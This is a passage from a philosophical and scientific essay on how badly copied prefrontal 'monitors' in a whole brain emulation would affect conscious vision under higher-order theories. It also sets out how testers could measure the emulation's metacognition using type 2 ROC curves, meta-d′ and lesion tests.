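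Herzog and colleagues anticipate some replies. Size alone cannot be what small networks lack, because a chain of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its neighbours, seems no likelier to be conscious than a chain of three. Cleverness cannot be the difference either, since a basic calculator is better than most people at finding the square root of 2. If small networks do have a faint consciousness of their own, it is hard to explain why a brain, which contains billions of them, has a single consciousness rather than billions. An emulation would raise the same question.

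Doerig and colleagues turn the problem into a dilemma for higher-order theories. If a higher-order thought is any two-stage computation, tiny networks have them. If it is human thinking in the everyday sense, we can no longer use the theory to tell which other systems could be conscious. On the first reading, almost any emulation would have higher-order thoughts. On the second, we would have no way to judge whether an emulation's states are enough like human thoughts.

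Brown, Lau and LeDoux (2019) seem exposed to the first horn of the dilemma when they say in *The Misunderstood Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness* that their theory "assumes minimal cognitive functions". They were answering the complaint that higher-order theories make experience too intellectual, which is hard to do without making the small-network problem worse.

Michel and Lau reply that a few neurons in a hierarchy satisfy neither Rosenthal's theory nor Lau's. Rosenthal's theory requires concepts, which small networks probably lack. The reality monitor in Lau's theory must distinguish signals produced by the brain from those caused by the world, and meaningful signals from noise. Most importantly, it must send its output to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions. The three-neuron network separates signals from noise crudely and meets neither of the other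 requirements. C cannot combine "there is something red here" with other beliefs, or resist it in the light of evidence.

Michel and Lau's reply excludes the three neurons, but they do not say how general the reasoning system has to be. It is unclear whether a network with a few dozen beliefs and some simple rules for revising them would qualify. Doerig and colleagues also warn that when theorists add an ingredient to exclude small networks, it may turn out to explain more about consciousness than the original mechanism. A critic could say that general reasoning makes Lau's agent conscious and that the monitor merely supplies it with information. Michel and Lau can answer that the monitor distinguishes a seen dot from an unseen one, which reasoning alone does not. That is a good answer about which of a person's perceptions are conscious, but it is less helpful about whether a given system,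 such as an emulation, has any conscious states at all.

Scientists disagree about how much weight the argument deserves. Michel and Lau point out that it also threatens several theories that Doerig and colleagues had judged safe from it. In their *Response to commentaries on 'hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness'*, Doerig and colleagues report general agreement that a theory must explain the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, but controversy about their other criteria. The argument rests on the intuition that tiny networks are not conscious, which no experiment can check because such networks cannot report anything. Still, most higher-order theorists share the intuition and have tried to accommodate it.

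A builder might be able to replace the monitor with a short program, but under Lau's condition that program would have to be part of a mind with concepts, beliefs and the ability to reason about them. Many of these abilities also depend on the prefrontal cortex. An emulation with a perfect visual cortex and a perfect programmed monitor could therefore still fail the condition if its makers had oversimplified the rest of the prefrontal cortex.

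## What happens when prefrontal function is copied badly and sensory cortex well

Emulators might well copy the visual cortex first, since scientists understand it better, and settle for a rough copy of the prefrontal cortex. Suppose this happens with the woman's emulation, so that its visual neurons respond to the red dot just as hers did. A faint dot produces an average signal of 2 and a blank screen an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. An accurate monitor with her criterion of 1 would pass 84 per cent of signals and 16 per cent of the noise. Here the signal is intact and every fault is in the prefrontal copy, whereas in the earlier example of sensory loss an injury weakened the signal and the monitor failed to adjust.

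If the emulation has a route to action that bypasses the monitor, as blindsight patients seem to have, the emulated woman can use it to choose which of two intervals contained the dot, and she will be right 92 per cent of the time however badly the monitor works. Lau's *A higher order Bayesian decision theory of consciousness* (2008) outlines three ways in which failures of higher-order representation might affect conscious perception. In all three, conscious perception can fail to match performance.

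The faults a bad copy could cause depend on how many things the higher-order state encodes. Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025), in *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, count one in Fleming's model (signal strength), two in Lau's, and more in Brown's, where the higher-order state also encodes the content of the sensory state. A bad copy of Fleming's monitor could therefore make a colour disappear but could not itself misrepresent it, while a bad copy of Brown's higher-order state could do either.

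### A monitor that sends nothing

The emulators may have left out the connections that carry the monitor's output. In that case, when an experimenter asks whether there was a dot, the emulated woman says no every time. She still picks the right interval 92 per cent of the time, and she would probably describe her choices as guesses. On Lau's theory, she has no conscious vision. Closer To Truth's *Lau's Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory* quotes him as saying that blindsight "occurs when a first-order representation occurs without the corresponding higher-order representation". The emulation would fit this description better than any blindsight patient does, because the patients have also lost part of the visual cortex.

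Her answers also depend on how her belief system treats the missing output. In Fleming's model, a higher-order state can represent that there is nothing there. If her belief system received this message, she would be confident that the screen was blank. If it received no message, she might have no opinion, just as people have no opinion about what is behind their heads. Programs also sometimes read a missing value as zero. If zero were both the address of some group of visual neurons and the code for "real", she might constantly see whatever those neurons represented.

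On Rosenthal's theory, some experience could return, because an unconscious inference can produce a higher-order thought. The emulated woman's hand keeps moving to the right answer. If she unconsciously inferred from this that she was seeing a dot, then on his view she would consciously see one. If she inferred only that she was seeing something, her experience would have no definite colour or shape.

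### A noisy monitor

Now suppose that the output arrives, but the monitor's simulated neurons fire more erratically than the originals and add a random error to each signal. If these errors have a standard deviation of 1.73, the total is

√(1² + 1.73²) ≈ 2

The monitor then passes 69 per cent of signals and 31 per cent of noise. The emulated woman misses more dots than before and reports more that were not there. The monitor may classify the same response in her visual cortex as a dot on one trial and as noise on the next, and on Lau's theory her experience varies with it. She still picks the correct interval 92 per cent of the time if she uses the bypass, but would do so only 76 per cent of the time if she relied on the monitor's output, because d′ there is 1.

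The example of unattended patterns gave the same figures of 69 and 31 per cent, but with the noise in the sensory signal. We could not tell from her yes and no answers which part of the emulation was noisy. Peters and Azimi Asrari mention several models of confidence that add noise or bias at the level of self-monitoring. Such noise could make her confidence a poor guide to her accuracy, as it was for Fleming's patients.

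Even an extremely noisy monitor would not make her blind. If the total standard deviation were 10, 54 per cent of signals and 46 per cent of noise would pass. She would see dots about as often as before, but they would be almost unrelated to what was on the screen.

Emulators could reduce the noise by running several copies of the monitor and averaging their results. If three copies made independent errors, the total standard deviation would fall to 1.41, and 76 per cent of signals and 24 per cent of the noise would pass. Averaging would not correct an error that every copy shared, such as a wrong criterion. Kirkeby-Hinrup argues that parallel streams of processing in the brain may similarly guard against corruption, but that they need a mechanism to settle disagreements between them, which can also fail.

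### A criterion in the wrong place

If the criterion is 4 instead of 1, only about one faint dot in 44 passes, and almost no noise does. The emulated woman therefore behaves much as if the monitor sent nothing. If the monitor's output is just yes or no, she sees the dots that pass as clearly as the original woman would have, because the pointer leads to an undamaged sensory state. She also sees most strong stimuli normally, since a bright dot with an average signal of 5 passes 84 per cent of the time.

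Emulators could cause this error without ever setting a criterion. Peters and Azimi Asrari propose that the brain estimates the uncertainty in a sensory state by combining a current reading with a learned expectation of how much uncertainty is usual. They express this with Bayes' rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

p(uncertainty | reading) ∝ p(reading | uncertainty) × p(uncertainty)

The last term is the learned expectation. Suppose, for simplicity, that the monitor estimates the standard deviation of the noise by averaging its reading and its expectation, and passes any signal above that estimate. The reading is correct at 1. If the emulators copied the expectation as 4, the estimate would be 2.5, and only 31 per cent of signals would pass. With other weightings, the criterion could fall anywhere from 1, if the monitor used only its reading, to 4, if it used only its expectation.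 How badly a wrong expectation affects her vision therefore depends on how much weight the monitor gives it.

A criterion of 0 passes 98 per cent of signals and half of the noise, so she reports a dot on half of the blank trials. On Lau's theory, these false dots are conscious hallucinations. They would look like real dots, since the pointers would lead to the neurons that represent dots. She might learn not to trust them and tell the experimenter that the screen was probably blank, but she would still see them. Michel cites studies in which the shape of the paracingulate sulcus, the frontal fold linked to telling real events from imagined ones, differed between people with schizophrenia who hallucinate and those who don't. This fits the idea that faulty monitoring contributes to hallucinations, but an anatomical difference doesn't show what causes them.

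She would also mistake more of her mental images for perceptions. Suppose picturing a dot raises the average signal to 0.5. She would take 31 per cent of these images for real dots with a criterion of 1, and 69 per cent with a criterion of 0.

### Pointers to the wrong states

The monitor may correctly classify the dot's signal as reliable but attach that label to the wrong address. Suppose the screen shows a red dot on the left and a blue edge on the right, and the address leads to the neurons that represent the edge. On Lau's theory, the emulated woman is conscious of the edge and not of the dot. She describes the edge confidently, but if the experimenter asks her to touch the dot, she may reach for it accurately through the bypass. If there is no blue edge, the address leads to neurons that are firing at random. Her belief system will then treat their noise as a reliable signal, because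 the dot's label is attached to their address.

Brown's version does not need pointers, but the equivalent fault would put "blue edge" into the higher-order state itself. She would then experience seeing a blue edge even if nothing in her visual cortex represented one.

A wrong address does no harm if the belief system looks up the contents with the same altered list, because the errors cancel out.

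The monitor might also give the same address to different states. The emulated visual cortex would distinguish red from blue, unlike the sensors of Lau's robot, but the monitor would merge them. The emulated woman might then use the bypass to sort red cards from blue ones by hand, while insisting that they all looked alike.

### Content that is too coarse

Suppose the 1,024 groups of visual neurons in the earlier example represent 1,024 features, but the prefrontal copy can represent only 16. On Rosenthal's and Brown's versions of the theory, the emulated woman would experience something reddish on the left, with no exact shade or shape, although the bypass might still let her match the shade on a colour chart.

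She might not notice anything missing, because of something like subjective inflation. Her higher-order state might represent her sensory states as detailed, which they are, while specifying hardly any of the details. Brown and colleagues write that people may experience their states as rich when their conscious experience lacks this richness. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the higher-order state alone determines what an experience is like. On that claim, if her experience is like seeing a rich scene, nothing else could make it poor.

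On the pointer view, the content comes from the sensory state, so coarse pointers would cause a different problem. With only 16 addresses, each would cover 64 groups of neurons. If the monitor marked an address as real because of the dot, it would also mark the noise in the other 63 groups as real. The emulated woman would see the dot in full detail but surrounded by clutter.

### How the other versions interpret the faults

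On Carruthers's version, a fault in the monitor affects experience only if the monitor controls which sensory states reach the theory-of-mind system. Errors in the theory-of-mind system would be more serious, since they could remove all the emulated woman's phenomenal consciousness at once. Rosenthal (2026), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, notes that a person could not tell by introspection whether she had an unconscious higher-order thought or only a disposition to have one, so the emulated woman could not settle his disagreement with Carruthers that way.

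Gennaro places the higher-order part of ordinary seeing further back in the brain, where the emulation is accurate, so on his view all these faults damage only introspection. Kriegel's theory gives the same result if the process that unites the parts of a conscious state does not depend on the prefrontal cortex. If that process does depend on it, a fault that separated the parts would end the experience.

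| Fault | Lau's theory | Rosenthal and Brown | Inner sense | Carruthers | Gennaro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No output | No visual experience | None, unless a thought about seeing arises in another way | None | Normal if the sensory states remain available | Normal |
| Added noise | Real and false dots come and go | The same, if noise affects when thoughts form | Grainy or unstable | Normal if the sensory states remain available | Normal |
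| Criterion too high | Only strong stimuli | The same, if the criterion controls when thoughts form | Only strong stimuli | Normal if weak signals remain available | Normal |
| Criterion too low | Noise looks real | The same, if the criterion controls when thoughts form | Noise looks real | Depends on which noise becomes available | Normal |
| Wrong pointers | A different sensory state becomes conscious | Whatever the mistaken higher-order state describes | Whatever the scanner represents | Whichever state is available | Normal |
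| Coarse content | Full detail, with clutter if the pointers are coarse | Few details, though it may seem rich | Blurred | Full detail | Normal |

### Why behaviour misleads

A badly copied prefrontal cortex would also damage planning, working memory and the ability to report. The 92 per cent accuracy in the forced-choice task therefore depends on the emulated woman understanding the instructions, remembering the first interval and answering the question. If she lost track of the task on half the trials and pressed a button at random, she would be right only 71 per cent of the time, even if her visual cortex and the bypass worked perfectly. If she did not respond at all, she might have no experience, or she might see the dot but be unable to remember the question or start a reply. Some people recovering from akinetic mutism have reported that they were conscious throughout their silence.

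Fluent answers could also mislead. If a wiring error let signals from the visual cortex reach her speech areas directly, she might say "I see a red dot" without any monitor or higher-order thought. According to Brown and colleagues, some higher-order theorists hold that a person who says this is reporting a thought that she sees a red dot. On that view, a sincere report is good evidence of experience, but the same words from a faulty emulation might not be.

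Success at more demanding tasks would not settle whether the emulation sees consciously either. Brown and colleagues ask readers to imagine holding a few abstract shapes in mind for several seconds. People who have no vivid mental images can usually do this easily, so information can be available throughout the mind without an experience like seeing. An emulation might likewise remember the dot's position and use it in a plan without having consciously seen the dot. On Rosenthal's view, consciousness probably has little function, so losing it might hardly change her behaviour. Lau's theory predicts a bigger change, because she would lose the persistent urge to believe in what was in front of her.

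Brown and colleagues suggest that some areas on the inner surface of the prefrontal cortex and in the insula may construct the first-order states involved in emotions, which areas further to the side and front then represent. If so, bad copying could damage both levels of an emotion but only the higher-order level of vision. They also report that threats can activate the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, and trigger bodily responses unconsciously. An emulation with an accurate amygdala might therefore flinch and show a racing simulated heartbeat without feeling afraid.

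The dispute over whether blindsight patients lack experience is simpler in the emulated woman's case. Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, attributes blindsight to poor conscious vision combined with cautious reporting, and Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept this as an alternative explanation of some studies. The emulated woman's visual signals are as good as the original's, so only cautious reporting could apply to her. *Deflating inflation* objects that Ko and Lau assume without argument that criteria and confidence ratings reveal visual experience. The same objection applies to anyone who infers from her answers that she has no visual experience.

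Researchers are divided on the general issue. Peters and Lau (2015) report a survey in which 94 per cent of respondents believed in subliminal processing, but 64 per cent did not think anyone had convincingly demonstrated it. Peters and Lau attribute this division largely to the same uncertainty about what a person's criterion governs. *The nature of blindsight* connects the dispute to a broader disagreement over whether unconscious cognition exists or is only degraded conscious processing.

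A theorist who locates consciousness in the sensory cortex would say that the emulated woman's experience is the same whichever fault she has, because her visual neurons respond identically in each case. When the monitor sends nothing, she sees the dot but cannot use or report what she sees. When the criterion is 0, she may misjudge noise without hallucinating anything. This theorist can accept that some sensory states are unconscious. *Consciousness and Criterion* (Phillips 2016) discusses Block's claim that some neglect patients, who fail to notice things on one side of space, see them unconsciously. The theorist might say that sensory activity is conscious only if it reaches a certain strength or involves signals returning to the primary visual cortex, but an accurate copy would reproduce both features. This account of her experience could fail if the faulty prefrontal copy sent bad signals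 back and disturbed the visual cortex. Otherwise, behaviour cannot show whether this theorist or Lau is right, because both expect the same answers from her.

### Fewer, less accurate or fainter experiences

On Lau's theory, some faults in the monitor reduce experience and others do not. Suppose a dot appears on half of the trials, and the emulated woman sees one whenever the monitor lets through either a signal or noise.

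| State of the monitor | Signals that pass | Noise that passes | Trials on which she sees a dot | Share of those trials with a real dot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 84% | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| No output | 0% | 0% | 0% | None to count |
| Noise added | 69% | 31% | 50% | 69% |
| Criterion of 4 | 2% | Almost none | 1% | Nearly all |
| Criterion of 0 | 98% | 50% | 74% | 66% |

Added noise leaves the emulated woman with as many experiences of dots as before, but fewer of them are accurate. A high criterion leaves her with very few experiences, nearly all accurate, and a low criterion gives her more than the original woman had. Brown and colleagues caution that higher-order theorists do not usually think more prefrontal activity means more consciousness. Similarly, the quality of a prefrontal copy is not a good measure of how much experience there is.

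Her experiences could also become fainter without becoming rarer, because on the joint-determination view the higher-order state determines how vivid an experience is. If a fault weakened "vividly perceiving" to "faintly perceiving", she would still see every detail of the dot, but only faintly. Chalmers imagined someone whose experience fades while she insists that it is as bright as ever. The emulated woman could instead report that her experience is faint, because the state that makes it faint could also lead her to say so.

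Whether the loss would be gradual depends partly on whether we look at the number of experiences, which declines smoothly, or at a single experience, which is either present or absent. As the criterion rises from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, the share of signals that pass falls from 84 per cent to 50, 16 and 2. Pointers could fail more abruptly. If each of the 10 bits in an address had a 1 per cent chance of error, about 90 per cent of addresses would arrive intact, but with a 10 per cent chance of error, only about 35 per cent would. Lau's addresses degrade more gently than binary numbers because similar stimuli have similar addresses, so a small error might make red look orange rather than make a dot look like an edge.

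The loss would probably be sudden if a part that every experience depends on failed. Lau's monitor is such a part if the brain has only one. On Rosenthal's version, the emulated woman could instead lose her higher-order thoughts one at a time. Brown and colleagues suggest that the higher-order network may be a flexible group of areas that the brain assembles as needed. An emulation with this arrangement might tolerate several badly copied areas, then fail when too few well-copied ones were left.

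In his argument about misrepresentation, Kirkeby-Hinrup rejects the idea that any corruption at all might abolish experience. He distinguishes the processes that a person needs in order to be conscious at all from those that only shape what she is conscious of. Damage to the second kind need not end consciousness, and he tentatively infers that damage to some of the first kind need not either. If he were wrong, even a slightly inaccurate copy of those processes would have no experience. But living brains also make small errors constantly, so it would be hard to explain how people stay conscious if any error ended experience. Experience might still tolerate errors up to some point and then disappear. Patients' reports could not easily reveal that point, since someone who had passed it would have no experience to describe.

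## How to test an emulation for working metarepresentation

Because a faulty monitor can leave an emulation's choices as accurate as ever, testers have to measure how well it judges its own perception separately from how well it perceives. Psychologists already do this with people, and testers could adapt their methods in five steps:

1. Before scanning the original person, record how accurately she does a set of tasks and how well her confidence tracks her accuracy.
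2. Adjust the difficulty of each task until the emulation is right as often as she was.
3. Measure how well the emulation's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.
4. Test whether the emulation can tell what it sees from what it imagines.
5. Disturb the part that probably contains the monitor, and check whether the abilities in steps 3 and 4 suffer while task performance stays the same.

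### The original person's profile

Testers need scores from the original person because healthy people differ widely. In the study of surgical patients by Fleming and colleagues, metacognitive efficiency on the dot task had a standard deviation of about 0.3 among both the healthy people and the patients with prefrontal lesions, so the two groups overlapped although their averages were far apart. An emulation that scored as low as the average patient might have a damaged monitor, or it might be a faithful copy of someone who was never good at judging their own perception.

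In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (2025), Linssen and Koene of the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, apply the same reasoning to other abilities. They define fidelity as how closely an emulation matches the person it copies, so a faithful copy of someone with dyslexia should be dyslexic. They suggest testing immediately after the upload, because life without a biological body may soon change a person's goals and personality.

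Testers could take most of the confidence task from Fleming's study. Participants there practised choosing between the circles before they practised rating their confidence, and they received no feedback during the main experiment. Without feedback after each trial, they couldn't adjust their ratings to fit the results and had to rely on what they could already tell about their own performance.

### The type 2 ROC curve

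Suppose the woman sees 200 striped patterns and says whether each one tilts left or right. Psychologists call this a type 1 judgement, because it is about the stimulus. After each answer, she says whether her confidence is high or low. This is a type 2 judgement, because it is about her own answer.

Two emulations might each answer 150 of 200 questions correctly, making both 75 per cent accurate. The one with a sound monitor gives high confidence on 105 of its right answers (70 per cent) and 15 of its 50 wrong answers (30 per cent). The one with a broken monitor gives high confidence on 75 of its right answers and 25 of its wrong answers, which is 50 per cent of each.

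We can plot each emulation as a point on a graph, with the share of wrong answers that received high confidence (F) on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers that did (H) on the vertical axis. Joining the point to the bottom-left and top-right corners gives a simple type 2 ROC curve (the letters stand for "receiver operating characteristic"). The area under it is

area = (1 + H − F) / 2

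The area is (1 + 0.7 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.70 for the working monitor and 0.50 for the broken one. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A scale from 1 to 6 has five cut-offs between low and high confidence, so it gives five points and a more accurate curve.

Two hundred trials are enough to tell these monitors apart, but not to detect a subtle fault. With only 50 wrong answers, the margin of error around 0.70 is about 0.07. An emulation could do 20,000 trials and reduce its margin to less than 0.01. The original woman could not do that many, so the uncertainty in her record would limit the comparison.

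### Computing meta-d′

The area depends on how hard the task is as well as on the monitor. Suppose the woman's internal signal is usually negative for left-tilted stripes and positive for right-tilted ones. She answers by its sign and is confident when it is far enough from zero. If she is right 75 per cent of the time, her d′ is 1.35. If she is also confident about 70 per cent of her right answers, she will be confident about 40 per cent of her wrong ones, and the area will be 0.65. If an easier task raises her accuracy to 90 per cent, the same monitor will produce an area of 0.79. A monitor with half the efficiency would produce 0.64 on the easier task, so testers who had not matched performance could mistake a faulty emulation for a sound one.

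Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ that an ideal observer, whose confidence uses exactly the signal behind her choice, would need in order to produce the confidence ratings we recorded. For an observer with no bias towards left or right, and with one confidence cut-off c on each side of zero, it is the value of m that satisfies

H = Φ(m/2 − c) / Φ(m/2),  F = Φ(−m/2 − c) / Φ(−m/2)

With H at 0.7 and F at 0.3, the solution is m = 1.74 and c = 0.71. When H and F are equal, as they are for the broken monitor, m is 0. Dividing m by d′ gives metacognitive efficiency. With more confidence levels, there are more equations than unknowns, so a computer searches for the value of m that fits best.

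| Monitor | High confidence when right | High confidence when wrong | Type 2 area | Meta-d′ | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound monitor in the example | 105 of 150 | 15 of 50 | 0.70 | 1.74 | 1.29 |
| Monitor using only the signal behind the choice | 105 of 150 | 20 of 50 | 0.65 | 1.34 | 0.99 |
| Broken monitor | 75 of 150 | 25 of 50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The sound monitor's efficiency is above 1, so its confidence depended on something the choice did not. The monitor may have received more evidence after the emulation answered, or some trials may have been easier than others.

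A monitor with a misplaced criterion might still pass this test. Testers should therefore also ask the emulation whether a faint pattern appeared at all, on trials with and without one, and compare its answers with the original's.

### Finding out what the monitor expects

If the emulated woman's criterion is wrong, the monitor may be misreading the current noise or expecting the wrong amount. Peters and Azimi Asrari point out that psychologists have measured people's expectations about the world, such as where light usually comes from, by varying how noisy the stimulus is. Testers could measure the monitor's expectations about noise in a similar way.

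In the earlier example, the emulation's monitor expected a noise standard deviation of 4 when the true figure was 1, so it estimated 2.5 and used that as its criterion. Testers could work out the criterion from how often the emulated woman reported dots when they were present and when they were absent. If they then raised the true noise to 2, her criterion would rise to 3. Because the criterion would rise by half as much as the noise, the monitor must give its reading half the weight. The reading of 1 contributed 0.5 to the original estimate, and the expectation of 4 contributed the other 2. The builders could use this calculation to find which part to repair, provided that the readings are accurate and the two weights add up to 1.

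Brain imaging gives less direct evidence about such estimates. Van Bergen, Jehee and colleagues can estimate from a scan how uncertain the visual cortex's representation of a tilted pattern is, and people's judgements are more variable when this uncertainty is higher. Peters and Azimi Asrari argue that the result shows only that sensory uncertainty affects decisions. A person with blurred vision makes more mistakes whether or not she realises it is blurred. Testers who measured the noise in an emulated visual cortex would likewise learn about the first-order state but not about the monitor. To find the monitor's estimate, they would need to look for activity that matches the emulated woman's confidence even when she misjudges the noise.

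Peters and Azimi Asrari looked for the brain's learned expectations with a generative AI model called NERD. They used scans of people learning to change their own brain activity, who knew only how close they were to a hidden target. NERD learned a similar task by removing noise in steps, and its learned noise patterns accounted for some of the differences in how well individuals did. The finding is suggestive, but applying it to the brain assumes that people also solve the task by reducing noise, which has not been tested.

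### Telling seen dots from imagined ones

In the fourth step, the emulated woman pictures a dot while the screen shows either a faint dot or nothing, and then says whether a dot was really there. A human participant can give only one unprepared answer, but testers could restore an emulation to a state saved before the question and ask again, so that every trial was its first. They would have to vary the random noise in the simulated neurons, or the same starting state would produce the same answer each time. The original woman could give only one unprepared answer, so for this step the testers might have to compare the emulation with a group of people.

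Testers could also select trials on which a seen dot and an imagined dot caused equally strong activity in the emulated visual cortex. If her monitor tracked only strength, as in Fleming's model, she should not be able to tell these dots apart. On Lau's theory, the monitor also classifies where a signal came from, so she might succeed. Overly vivid imagination could not explain errors on these matched trials.

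### Removing the monitor

Nobody has an emulation to try the fifth step on, but Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, tried something similar on simple artificial agents that move around a grid. One network processes an agent's view of the grid, and a second carries information from each moment to the next. A workspace of four memory slots feeds into the choice of action. Another component, which Phua calls the self-model, receives 89 numbers that describe the second network, the workspace, how strongly the agent favours each action, and how uncertain it is. The self-model gets no direct input from the grid. It condenses the numbers into a summary, and the agent's confidence depends on that summary alone.

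Each agent had to identify which of two noisy cues had appeared and go to the matching place. On half the trials it then rated its confidence from 0 to 1. Phua trained the agents to imitate a program that always had the right answer, and trained the confidence output to predict whether the agent's own answer would be correct.

Phua then replaced the self-model's summary with zeros and changed nothing else. Across 20 separately trained agents, average accuracy went from 88.5 to 88.2 per cent, while the type 2 area fell from 0.92 to 0.50. The agents always gave a confidence of about 0.54. Replacing the summary with noise had the same effect. When Phua left the self-model alone and disabled the workspace, the area fell to 0.49, so the self-model did not help without a workspace to monitor.

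The experiment shows that a fault can barely change an agent's accuracy but clearly disrupt its confidence. It is much weaker evidence on whether good confidence needs a separate monitor, because Phua gave confidence no other source. Once the summary was constant, confidence had to be constant too, and constant confidence always gives an area of 0.50. A brain may have several sources of confidence, so removing one from an emulation would probably have a smaller effect. Phua also calls the result a double dissociation, but that would require other damage that harmed task performance and spared confidence, and the paper reports none.

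In another of Phua's experiments, agents without a self-model fell to 75 per cent accuracy when noise in the workspace reached about 4 per cent of the signal's size. Agents with a self-model stayed above 75 per cent even when the noise reached 50 per cent, and they did so even with the self-model switched off. Their robustness therefore came from the rest of the network. An emulation may likewise cope well with noise because of connections that the original brain developed while its monitor was working, so robustness is weak evidence that the copied monitor works.

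None of this shows that removing a monitor removes experience. Phua says the agents are not conscious and limits the claims to how information becomes available for report and action. The paper compares the damaged agents to blindsight patients, but those patients report losing visual experience they used to have. The agents' confidence scores would be low whether they had lost visual experience or never had any.

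In an emulation, testers would silence the presumed monitor, then restore it and silence an equally large area elsewhere for comparison. If only the first change made the emulated woman's confidence less accurate and left her less able to tell seen dots from imagined ones, while she still judged 75 per cent of the stripes correctly, that would be good evidence that the presumed monitor does metarepresentation. If silencing it changed nothing, the testers might have chosen the wrong area, or the copy of the monitor might never have worked. The earlier steps help to decide which, because a normal score in them shows that some part of the emulation is monitoring its perception.

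### Whether a general test battery would catch the fault

Linssen and Koene propose a broad set of tests for choosing how much detail an emulation needs. Some compare neural activity, including firing rates, synchrony and responses to stimuli. The others are mostly standard psychological tests of reasoning, memory, language, planning, attention and movement, along with questions about the person's own memories. Metacognition appears only as one topic in a questionnaire about everyday self-control and organisation. The emulated woman might answer this questionnaire from inherited memories of how the original behaved, in which case a broken monitor would hardly affect her answers.

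Results from Fleming's patients suggest that the other psychological tests could miss the fault too. The patients judged their own perceptions badly, but did not differ reliably from the healthy group in verbal ability, perceptual reasoning, working memory, processing speed or switching attention. However, they scored about ten points lower on several of these tests, and the study had so few patients that it could have missed modest differences. Comparing an emulation with its own original would be more sensitive than comparing small groups.

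The tests of neural activity would catch some faults in a monitor. Linssen and Koene warn that if a simulation advances in time steps that are too long, its neurons may fire in step when real ones would not. Suppose the monitor averages 100 neurons, each with a standard deviation of 1. If their noise is independent, the standard deviation of the average is 0.1. If the noise in every pair has a correlation of 0.2, it is

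√((1 + 99 × 0.2) / 100) ≈ 0.46

A monitor that still expected 0.1 would accept far too much noise as real, and a test of synchrony would reveal the cause. But these tests could miss pointers to the wrong states, because the neurons might still fire at normal rates and in normal patterns. Linssen and Koene acknowledge that researchers cannot yet generally interpret such activity, and call even a comprehensive battery of tests necessary but not sufficient.

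Testers could easily improve the battery by asking for a confidence rating after every answer in its existing memory and perception tests. They would need ratings for both, because Fleming's patients judged the accuracy of their memories normally but that of their perceptions poorly.

### Higher-order items in lists of indicators

Researchers who ask whether AI systems are conscious often use lists of indicators, which are properties that theories of consciousness treat as evidence for it. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues published an influential list in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, and they followed it with another paper in 2025. Four of the 14 indicators in the 2023 list come from higher-order theories, and they closely follow Lau's:

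- perceptual systems that are noisy or can generate their own activity
- a monitor that distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise
- a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions, with a strong tendency to update its beliefs according to the monitor's output
- a way of coding stimuli that produces a quality space

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combines 206 indicators with 13 views of consciousness to estimate how likely a system is to be conscious. In its version of higher-order theory, by far the most important feature is self-modelling, meaning that a system maintains a model of its own abilities, states and characteristics. The presence or absence of this feature counts overwhelmingly for or against consciousness. One indicator, "Metacognition", covers whether a system can represent and monitor its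 own knowledge, confidence or decision-making.

An emulation with an accurate visual cortex but a broken monitor would score differently on the two lists. It would meet the 2023 list's items for noisy perception and a quality space but not the one for a monitor. It might do well on the Digital Consciousness Model, because the emulated woman could still know her own name, habits and limits, and so have a rich self-model. The 2023 list is therefore more useful for testing Lau's theory, while the broader model is closer to the general idea that consciousness involves representing one's own mind.

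Most of the scores in Shiller and colleagues' model are experts' estimates of how likely a system is to have each property. The researchers admit that an expert's theoretical views may influence these estimates. They hope to apply the model to whole brain emulations one day but expect difficulty finding enough experts on unfamiliar systems. An expert who had a long conversation with the emulated woman would probably credit her with metacognition, but her meta-d′ would be better evidence of it.

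### How the tests can mislead

An emulation can give accurate confidence ratings without monitoring itself. Suppose half the 200 patterns have clear stripes and half have faint ones, and the emulation gets 95 of the clear patterns right and 55 of the faint ones. A simple program that gave high confidence whenever the stripes were clear would do so for 95 of the 150 right answers and 5 of the 50 wrong ones. Its type 2 area would be 0.77, higher than the sound monitor's. To prevent this, testers should keep the stripes equally clear throughout. They could also add noise to the emulated visual cortex after the pattern appeared. If the emulated woman's confidence depended on her internal state, it should fall on those trials even though the picture was the same.

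Tasks that are too easy cause a different problem, because the area cannot be calculated when there are no wrong answers. A few of Phua's agents made no mistakes, and when Phua scored them as 0.50 in one analysis, the average for intact agents was 0.86 instead of 0.92. Matching the emulation's accuracy to the original's at about 75 per cent avoids this. But matching can hide a visual fault, so testers should also report how much easier or harder they had to make the task.

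Reports may also be habits of speech. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a framework from researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, note that language models often write that they are unsure, but that this does not reliably track their actual uncertainty. The models learned the phrase from human writing. An emulation copies a brain instead of learning from text, but a similar problem could arise when its builders tune it. Linssen and Koene suggest adjusting a model's settings to achieve the highest fidelity for a given budget. If the measure of fidelity included confidence ratings, the emulation might produce the right ratings in the wrong way. Builders should therefore keep some confidence tests out of the fitting process.

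Chandaria and colleagues describe a better check on self-reports. In a 2026 study, Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a language model's activity and asked whether it noticed anything. Some models detected the insertion and named the concept, though unreliably. Testers could similarly insert the pattern for a red dot into the emulated visual cortex at random moments while the screen was blank, then check her reports against the insertion times. A correct report would show that information about her visual state reached her speech. A wiring error that bypassed the monitor could also produce one, so testers should repeat the test with the monitor silenced.

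An emulation may give poor reports even though its monitor works. In a follow-up to Lindsey's study, Macar and colleagues found that language models detected about 50 per cent more of the inserted concepts once the researchers removed the models' trained tendency to refuse requests. The models already had the information, but something later in the process kept it out of their answers. Similarly, an emulation with a working monitor but a badly copied working memory might fail to explain how sure it was. Testers could use simpler measures, such as whether the emulated woman accepts a bet on her answer or how long she will wait for a reward that depends on it.

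### What full access adds

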